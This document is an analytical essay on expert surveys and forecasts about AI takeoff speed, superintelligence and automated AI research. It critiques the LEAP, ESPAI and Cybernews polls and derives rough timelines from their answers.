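Twenty interviewees gave a clear view on what companies would do with AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the vaguer prediction that companies and governments will increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

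The most common reason people gave for expecting secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people said that computing power is limited, so a company that serves customers has less left for its own research. People in 10 interviews made the opposite argument, that companies can't hold back products because they need revenue and investors.

This is relevant to the ESPAI question about explosive technological progress. If companies use most of their computing power to improve AI, AI could advance very fast while chemists and engineers elsewhere work with older systems. Global technological progress would speed up later than AI progress, and outsiders might not know anything unusual was happening.

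### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have very good records in forecasting tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in the first report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

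That conclusion comes from forecasts about other things. For example, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Such a forecast suggests how capable the expert expects AI to be by a certain year, but not how fast they expect it to improve after HLMI.

The LEAP question closest to one about the speed of progress is a choice between three scenarios for the end of 2030. Each describes what AI can do at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reproduces the slow scenario in full. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write literature reviews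 as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. Household robots can load a dishwasher slowly.

In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced these predicted vote shares as the chances experts gave each scenario.

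Bouchard criticised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 November 2025. The first complaint about the wording was that the announcement left out "best matching". The words matter because a world can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything in it. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, agreed three days later to add the qualification but defended calling the numbers probabilities. On 20 November Bouchard added the objection about vote shares, pointing out that forecasting 55 percent of the vote for a candidate does not mean giving that candidate a 55 percent chance of winning.

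By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A few days later the blogger titotal published a longer account of the mistake, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The difference can be large. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that rapid progress really will be the best match. Let *a* be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. Her average expectation for the vote share is then

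*v* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An answer of 23 percent is compatible with very different values of *p*:

| Vote for "rapid" if it is the best match (*a*) | Vote for "rapid" if it isn't (*b*) | Implied probability (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

The vote share equals the probability if the whole panel is certain to recognise the right scenario. That seems unlikely, given how much people already disagree about what AI can do. Murphy said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard considered it close to human-level AI.

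Bouchard originally argued that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, which may have led panelists to expect more than they otherwise would. The forecasting site Metaculus, which Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Murphy replied that "best matching" allows panelists to choose "slow" even if they expect less than it describes. This is true, but the scenario could still have influenced their answers. Only a second version of the question, with a less ambitious slow scenario, could show how large any influence was.

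Murphy also wrote that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities and would be a poor basis for views about them. An intelligence explosion is one such possibility.

Even a correctly measured probability of the rapid scenario would not be comparable with the ESPAI's 20 percent for explosive progress within two years of HLMI, although the numbers look similar. A forecast for 2030 depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives, which the ESPAI question was designed to leave out. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later should expect few votes for "rapid" in 2030, despite believing in an extremely fast takeoff. Another who expects HLMI in 2029 and almost no progress for decades afterwards should expect many votes for it.

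In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave broadly similar forecasts. This makes it less likely that people in industry generally expect much faster progress than academics. It does not refute the divide that Field and colleagues describe, because only about a quarter of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

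### Indirect questions about automated research

In November and December 2025, the panel answered questions that the Forecasting Research Institute had designed around the idea that AI-driven AI research could cause an explosion of capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents the main results. They include forecasts of test scores, hiring and the size of data centres, which are easier to check than superintelligence, but no forecasts of superintelligence itself.

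The median expert expected the capacity of the world's large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17 percent a year. The median expert also expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7 percent a year. Neither rate looks like an explosion, but a panelist who saw a 20 percent chance of one could still have given these numbers as her median forecast, because a median is not very sensitive to the top fifth of a distribution.

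The panel's forecast for one of these measures, a hard programming test, has already proved too low. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, and together they had solved three. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, although it still came about five years ahead of the forecast. Experts who underestimate AI progress before HLMI may also underestimate it afterwards, but one programming test is weak evidence for that.

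### The Cybernews poll

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 26.2 percent thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed. Another 21.4 percent expected it within two years, and 2.9 percent thought it would never exist. Only 5.9 percent thought superintelligence already existed.

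The sample is so small that 26.2 percent is 27 people and 5.9 percent is six. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 35 percent for the first figure and from 3 to 12 percent for the second.

The larger problem is that nobody can tell whom the respondents represent. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could qualify, even if the paper had not been peer reviewed. The published accounts give no response rate and no sampling frame (the list of people from which a sample is drawn). AI Impacts, by contrast, samples researchers who published at six named venues.

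Suppose that 10 percent of researchers believe self-improving AI exists, and that they are three times as likely as others to answer a poll about it. They will then make up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent, of the respondents. A larger poll would have the same bias. The ESPAI could have this bias too, but AI Impacts knows whom it invited and can compare those who answered with those who didn't, which is impossible without a list of invitees.

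The definitions are also open to interpretation. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Someone who focuses on "helping" may think that AI which writes much of its successor's code already qualifies, but anyone who focuses on the lack of human involvement will probably disagree.

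At least 21 of the 27 people who thought self-improving AI existed did not think superintelligence did, so they evidently did not think self-improvement produces superintelligence at once. Because the poll's definition of self-improving AI doesn't specify a speed, the 26.2 percent who thought it existed can't be cited as a quarter of researchers who believe an intelligence explosion has begun, or compared with the ESPAI ratings of the intelligence explosion argument.

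The 5.9 percent is also not comparable with the ESPAI's 10 percent for superintelligence within two years of HLMI. It is the share of people who hold a belief about the present, whereas the 10 percent is a typical person's probability for an event after a milestone most researchers still place in the future. The poll also has no equivalent of HLMI. Its milestone is AGI, defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Such a system need not be cheap or able to do physical work.

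Another of the poll's results bears more directly on takeoff. Playtech reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article in the French business magazine Alliancy, reports that 69.6 percent thought superintelligence would. So at least 17 people thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough without being sure that AGI does. They apparently saw an additional obstacle between human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

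Such an obstacle would not necessarily make a takeoff slow, because human-level machines might find the missing breakthrough within a few months. Cybernews asked respondents when they expected AGI and superintelligence. If it published each person's two answers together, they would give at least a rough idea of how long these 103 people expect it to take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

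## What the answers imply about the speed of takeoff

AI Impacts does not ask researchers whether takeoff will be fast or slow, and not all writers mean the same thing by those words. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines the speed of takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

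The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. In his blog post *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. At its current growth rate of about 3 percent a year, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside ordinary experience.

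The two definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI systems well short of HLMI help to double world output between 2036 and 2040, HLMI arrives in 2041, and superintelligence follows a week later. This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition but a slow one by Christiano's, because people would have had years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

Bostrom's definition is closer to the survey questions, which also measure time from a human-level milestone. Someone who gave the 2023 median answers would have divided her probability like this:

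| | Within 2 years of HLMI | Between 2 and 30 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A respondent who gives a 10 percent chance to a takeoff within two years can give at most a 10 percent chance to one lasting only days. Her estimate for the shorter takeoff could be far lower, because the two-year period also includes takeoffs lasting many months.

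Christiano's definition is harder to apply because it depends on economic growth before the economy first doubles in a year. AI Impacts asks about technology instead, and these questions only cover the years after HLMI.

### How long after HLMI

The medians give probabilities at two and thirty years but not in between. A simple way to fill the gap is to assume that from year two onwards, the event is equally likely to happen in every year in which it has not happened yet. If *P*(*t*) is the probability that it has happened within *t* years of HLMI, then

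*P*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *P*(2)) · exp(−*h*(*t* − 2))

Here *h* is roughly the chance per year. For superintelligence, *P*(2) is 0.10 and *P*(30) is 0.60, so *h* = ln(0.90/0.40)/28, or about 0.029. For explosive progress, *h* = ln(0.80/0.20)/28, or about 0.050. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Years after HLMI | Superintelligence | Explosive progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% |
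| 10 | 29% | 46% |
| 20 | 47% | 67% |
| 30 | 60% | 80% |

The probability of superintelligence reaches 50 percent about 22 years after HLMI, and the probability of explosive progress reaches 50 percent between 11 and 12 years after HLMI. A delay of 22 years is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

These delays depend on the assumed curve. If the probability instead rose in a straight line between the two medians, it would reach 50% after 24 years for superintelligence and 16 years for explosive progress. The waiting-time curve used earlier to compare the 2022 and 2023 answers gives 21 and 9 years. The estimate for superintelligence is therefore fairly steady, but the one for explosive progress could easily be off by several years. Strictly speaking, the medians only show that both delays are between two and thirty years.

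The medians also imply that superintelligence and explosive progress are each more likely per year in the first two years after HLMI than later. A 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years is about 5 percent a year, but the yearly chance afterwards is only about 3 percent. For explosive progress, the yearly chance falls from nearly 11 percent to about 5. This makes sense if machines are already far ahead of people at most work when HLMI arrives, because they might soon be far ahead at the remaining jobs too. Another possible explanation is that respondents who wanted to express a small chance wrote 10 percent instead of 5.

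The form of the question could matter more than the curve. Respondents gave later dates for HLMI when asked for probabilities than when asked for years, and the questions about the aftermath asked only for probabilities. In the HLMI answers that Adamczewski lists before any curve-fitting, the median respondent asked for years put a 50 percent chance 20 years away, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 40 years. If asking for probabilities also doubles the delays after HLMI, the even-odds points without that effect would be about 11 years for superintelligence and 6 for explosive progress. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to treat 22 years as a long estimate for superintelligence.

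### From delays to dates

Adding each delay to the expected year of HLMI gives a rough date:

| Edition | HLMI | Superintelligence | Explosive progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2091 | 2072 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2082 | 2071 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2069 | 2058 |

The 2016 date for superintelligence does not depend on the curve, because the thirty-year median that year was exactly 50 percent.

Between 2016 and 2023, the rough date for superintelligence moved 22 years earlier. Fourteen of those years come from the earlier HLMI forecast. The other eight come from the rise in the thirty-year median from 50 to 60 percent, which could be due to chance. For explosive progress, the whole 14-year shift comes from the HLMI forecast. So researchers' answers imply that a takeoff would begin much sooner than they thought in 2016, but give little reason to think it would be faster once it began.

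The dates themselves are too early, because medians don't generally add. For example, planning permission for a house extension might take 1, 2 or 30 months, each equally likely, and so might the building work. Each stage has a median of two months, and adding these gives four months. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include a 30-month wait, so the median total is 31 months.

HLMI forecasts have the same kind of long tail. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027, 20 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2047 and 80 percent by 2110. If the delay after HLMI does not depend on when HLMI arrives, combining a curve through those four points with the delay curve gives an even chance of superintelligence by about 2085 instead of 2069, when the chance is only about 38 percent. The same calculation moves the date for explosive progress from 2058 to about 2069.

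The same calculation gives about a 6 percent chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 10 percent chance of explosive progress. Someone worried mainly about being caught unprepared might find those figures more useful than either median date.

The dates also combine an HLMI forecast that averages the curves of 1,714 people with a superintelligence delay based on the median answers of about 280, so there may be no respondent who holds the combined view. They also depend heavily on the starting date. Adamczewski prefers to merge the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor, because their definitions are so similar, and to take medians instead of averages. This gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, and adding 22 years would put superintelligence in 2095.

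In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then extrapolated at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This is close to the HLMI forecast, but an AI system can reach human level in one area, such as speech recognition, without being able to do everything else. These starting dates for takeoff span more than thirty years, so uncertainty about when HLMI arrives affects the calendar date at least as much as uncertainty about what follows it.

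### Answers that seem to conflict

Respondents put the chance of explosive progress within thirty years of human-level machine intelligence at 80 percent, and the chance of superintelligence at 60 percent. A person who held both views would have to put between 20 and 40 percent on a future in which technological progress speeds up dramatically but machines do not become vastly better than people at every profession.

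Such a future is not contradictory, because a huge number of machines only slightly better than human researchers could speed up invention. The timing is harder to accept. On the curves above, explosive progress reaches a 50% chance about 11 years before superintelligence does. If technology improved ten times as fast throughout those 11 years, the world would make more than a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Machines would probably become vastly cheaper than human workers during that time, which is enough to meet the survey's definition of superintelligence.

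Part of the difference is probably due to the strict condition "all professions", because machines lagging in a single profession can delay superintelligence but hardly affect the average rate of technological progress. Respondents may also have taken "dramatically increase" to mean a modest speed-up and "vastly better" to mean a very demanding standard. In 2023, AI Impacts showed each participant only one of the questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

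The ratings of the intelligence explosion argument also seem hard to reconcile with the forecasts of explosive progress. The curve for explosive progress gives a probability of only about 31 percent by the fifth year after HLMI, and the other two curves give 26 and 35 percent. But when researchers rated the argument that AI could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, the median answer was "about even chance", or 41 to 60 percent. The first curve doesn't reach 41 percent until about eight years after HLMI.

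The medians alone do not prove a conflict, because the probability of explosive progress could jump from 20 percent by year two to 50 percent by year five. That would leave only 30 points for the next 25 years, which seems odd but is possible.

A better explanation is that the argument assumes AI does nearly all research and development, while HLMI means only that machines could do this work. If the median rating corresponds to about 43 percent, and if explosive progress within five years of HLMI requires AI to take over research almost at once, then the two results agree when the chance of AI taking over research that quickly is 0.31/0.43, or about 72 percent. It is reasonable to think there is roughly a one-in-four chance that laws, habits or shortages would keep people in charge of much research for a while.

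The word "could" in the argument also raises ratings without affecting the forecasts. If the takeover chance were 90 percent instead of 72, the two results would differ by only about eight points, which a loose reading of "could" might explain. The tension between the results is therefore weak evidence that respondents contradicted themselves.

### Whether researchers reject a fast takeoff

Sceptics of a fast takeoff could cite the survey to argue that AI researchers reject the idea. Their reasoning would be that a fast takeoff has to happen within two years of HLMI, and researchers give low probabilities to superintelligence and explosive progress in that time.

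The median answers were a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years and a 20 percent chance of explosive progress. In 2016 about three-quarters of respondents gave superintelligence a 25 percent chance or less, so the expectation of slower change was widespread. The case against Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would be over within days, is stronger still, because its probability can be no higher than the two-year figure.

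But most respondents in 2016 did not dismiss superintelligence, even if they thought it unlikely. Only about a quarter gave it a probability of 0 or 1 percent. About as many thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

The median chance that respondents gave to human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI was between 5 and 10 percent, depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues take the consistency of such answers as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a "nontrivial risk". By that standard, 10 percent for superintelligence and 20 percent for explosive progress are not trivial either. Researchers may be careless with small numbers, in which case neither result means much, but it would be inconsistent to take the extinction figure seriously and treat the takeoff figures,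 which are at least as high, as a dismissal of fast takeoff.

Whether a probability counts as low also depends on how it will be used. An investor who has to bet on a single outcome should bet against a takeoff within two years, but a government that would need ten years to prepare has good reason to start even if the chance is only 10 percent.

The sceptic's argument also assumes that a fast takeoff would have to happen after HLMI. This is its weakest part, because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, while an intelligence explosion requires only that AI be good enough at AI research. If machines learn to do AI research in 2035 but can't wire houses until 2045, AI progress could explode in the ten years before HLMI.

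### AI research before everything else

Respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do various parts of AI research, as well as when machines could replace AI researchers altogether. The table gives the year by which Grace and colleagues found at least a 50 percent chance of each milestone in 2023:

| Milestone | Kind of question | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open language model and improve its score on a chosen test | Task | By 2028 |
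| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | Task | 2035 |
| Carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for such a conference | Task | 2042 |
| HLMI | All tasks | 2047 |
| AI researcher | Occupation | Between 2050 and 2116 |
| Full automation of labor | All occupations | 2116 |

The range for the automation of AI researchers comes from a chart in the published version of the paper. The chart seems to list milestones in order of expected date. It places the automation of AI researchers after the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, expected in 2050, and after the automation of surgeons, but before full automation of labor.

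These forecasts can't be taken literally, because they put the automation of AI researchers several years after HLMI. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task that an AI researcher does, so it would make no sense for the job to become automatable later. Taken literally, the forecasts would count against the idea that AI research will be automated first, and the feedback loop would presumably start late.

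Respondents' expected date for full automation is almost seventy years later when they are asked about occupations instead of tasks, so forecasts about AI research are best compared with others of the same kind. When asked about tasks, respondents expected AI to write a conference paper by itself five years before HLMI. When asked about occupations, they expected AI researchers to be automated before all jobs were. In both comparisons, AI research is automated before the last kinds of work, so there is at least some time for a takeoff before HLMI.

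The five-year difference is a rough guide at best. It is not a huge lead, and writing one good paper is not the same as running a research programme. But the feedback loop can begin to speed up progress while AI does only part of the research.

The forecast for AI researchers has also changed more than those for other jobs. Grace and colleagues compared answers from 2022 and 2023 among respondents who had to supply years, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The year with a 50 percent chance moved earlier by these amounts:

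| Milestone | Shift between 2022 and 2023 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 22 years earlier | 9 to 35 years earlier |
| HLMI | 12 years earlier | 8 to 17 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 6 years earlier | 0 to 12 years earlier |
| Retail salesperson | 3 years earlier | 1 to 6 years earlier |
| Truck driver | No change | 2 years earlier to 3 years later |

Some of the large shift in the expected date for AI researchers is unsurprising, because distant dates have more room to move. But that date has also moved earlier since 2016, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople have moved later. Researchers seem to have become more willing to believe that machines could take their own jobs, and more cautious about some others.

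The expected date for automating the job of AI researcher also moved about ten years closer to the expected date for HLMI. This should make a takeoff before HLMI somewhat more plausible than it looked in 2022, although the confidence intervals overlap and the occupation question may well measure something different. People also skipped that question more often than any other. Only 90 percent of those who saw the version that asks for years answered it, compared with an average of 96 percent across the survey.

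### What an early takeoff would do to the answers

The question about explosive technological progress does not specify which earlier pace to compare with, so researchers with the same expectations could give very different answers. Two researchers might both expect AI progress to explode before HLMI, with technology already improving ten times as fast by then. One may see little chance of a further increase and answer 5 percent, which would look like scepticism about takeoff even though she expects one sooner than almost anyone else. The other might compare the future rate with today's and answer 95 percent.

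The superintelligence question is less vulnerable to this problem. If progress is already ten times faster when HLMI arrives, the next two years would bring roughly twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. The curve for superintelligence reaches 47 percent at twenty years. Someone who was certain of this speedup but otherwise held the typical view should therefore answer about 47 percent for two years instead of 10 percent.

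That puts a rough upper limit on the probability the typical respondent gave to an early explosion. If *q* is her probability that technology is already improving ten times as fast when HLMI arrives, then 0.47*q* can't be more than her total answer of 10 percent, so *q* can be at most about 21 percent. The limit is rough because the curve includes some futures in which progress speeds up after HLMI. Without them, the chance after twenty years would be less than 47 percent, and *q* could be higher. The calculation also assumes that respondents thought through the implications of their answers.

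A low probability of superintelligence soon after HLMI is some evidence against an earlier explosion in technology as a whole, because such an explosion should quickly carry machines well past HLMI. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion confined to AI software. If AI became brilliant at programming and mathematics but robots kept improving slowly, machines could be vastly better than people at computer-based work for years before HLMI, yet still not be vastly better at every profession two years after it.

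The answers suggest that most AI researchers doubt there will be a takeoff within two years of HLMI. They don't show that researchers expect little to happen until long after HLMI, or that researchers have ruled out an explosion in AI research before HLMI.

### How far automation has come

If a takeoff can start before HLMI, the amount of AI research that machines already do is a better early sign of it than any forecast for the years after HLMI. At Anthropic, the share of this research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent by August.

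That is still far from nearly all the work. Even if AI did its 26 percent instantly, the remaining 74 percent would limit research to about 1.35 times its current speed. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 percent of the work. This limit applies only to work that people would have done anyway. If AI also runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, research could speed up by more.

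If the share of the work done by AI follows a standard S-shaped curve through 1 percent in March and 26 percent in August, it would reach 90 percent around the start of 2027. Two points are a very poor basis for a projection, particularly when both come from the company that sells the AI. AI presumably takes over the easiest tasks first, so the rest should take longer. But even if they take ten times as long as the curve implies, AI would do 90 percent of the work by about mid-2030, well before 2047, the 2023 survey's date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

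The share also depends on how one divides the job into tasks. If a researcher has ten kinds of task and AI takes over nine, 90 percent of her tasks are automated. But if the tenth is deciding which experiments to run and takes half her time, her work goes only twice as fast. A company that counts tasks could therefore announce a much higher figure than one that counts hours.

To make such figures more meaningful, the research organisation Epoch AI suggests listing the tasks involved in AI research and development and tracking the fraction that AI can do. The list would be similar to O*NET, a database of the tasks in occupations across the US economy, but with much finer divisions, because O*NET is too coarse to capture work as new and specialised as AI research at a leading company. The list could also help people interpret test results, since an AI system that gets a high score on a programming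 test may be able to do only a few of the listed tasks.

Knowing the fraction would not settle how much progress will speed up. METR (2025) writes that "significant disagreement remains" about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. To find out where they disagree, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions.

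Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, but AI Impacts could use the same approach. It could ask researchers to assume that AI does 90 percent of the research work at a leading AI company, measured in hours, and then ask how likely AI progress is to become ten times faster within two years. This question would not require AI that can do physical work such as wiring a house, so respondents who expect an early takeoff could say so clearly.
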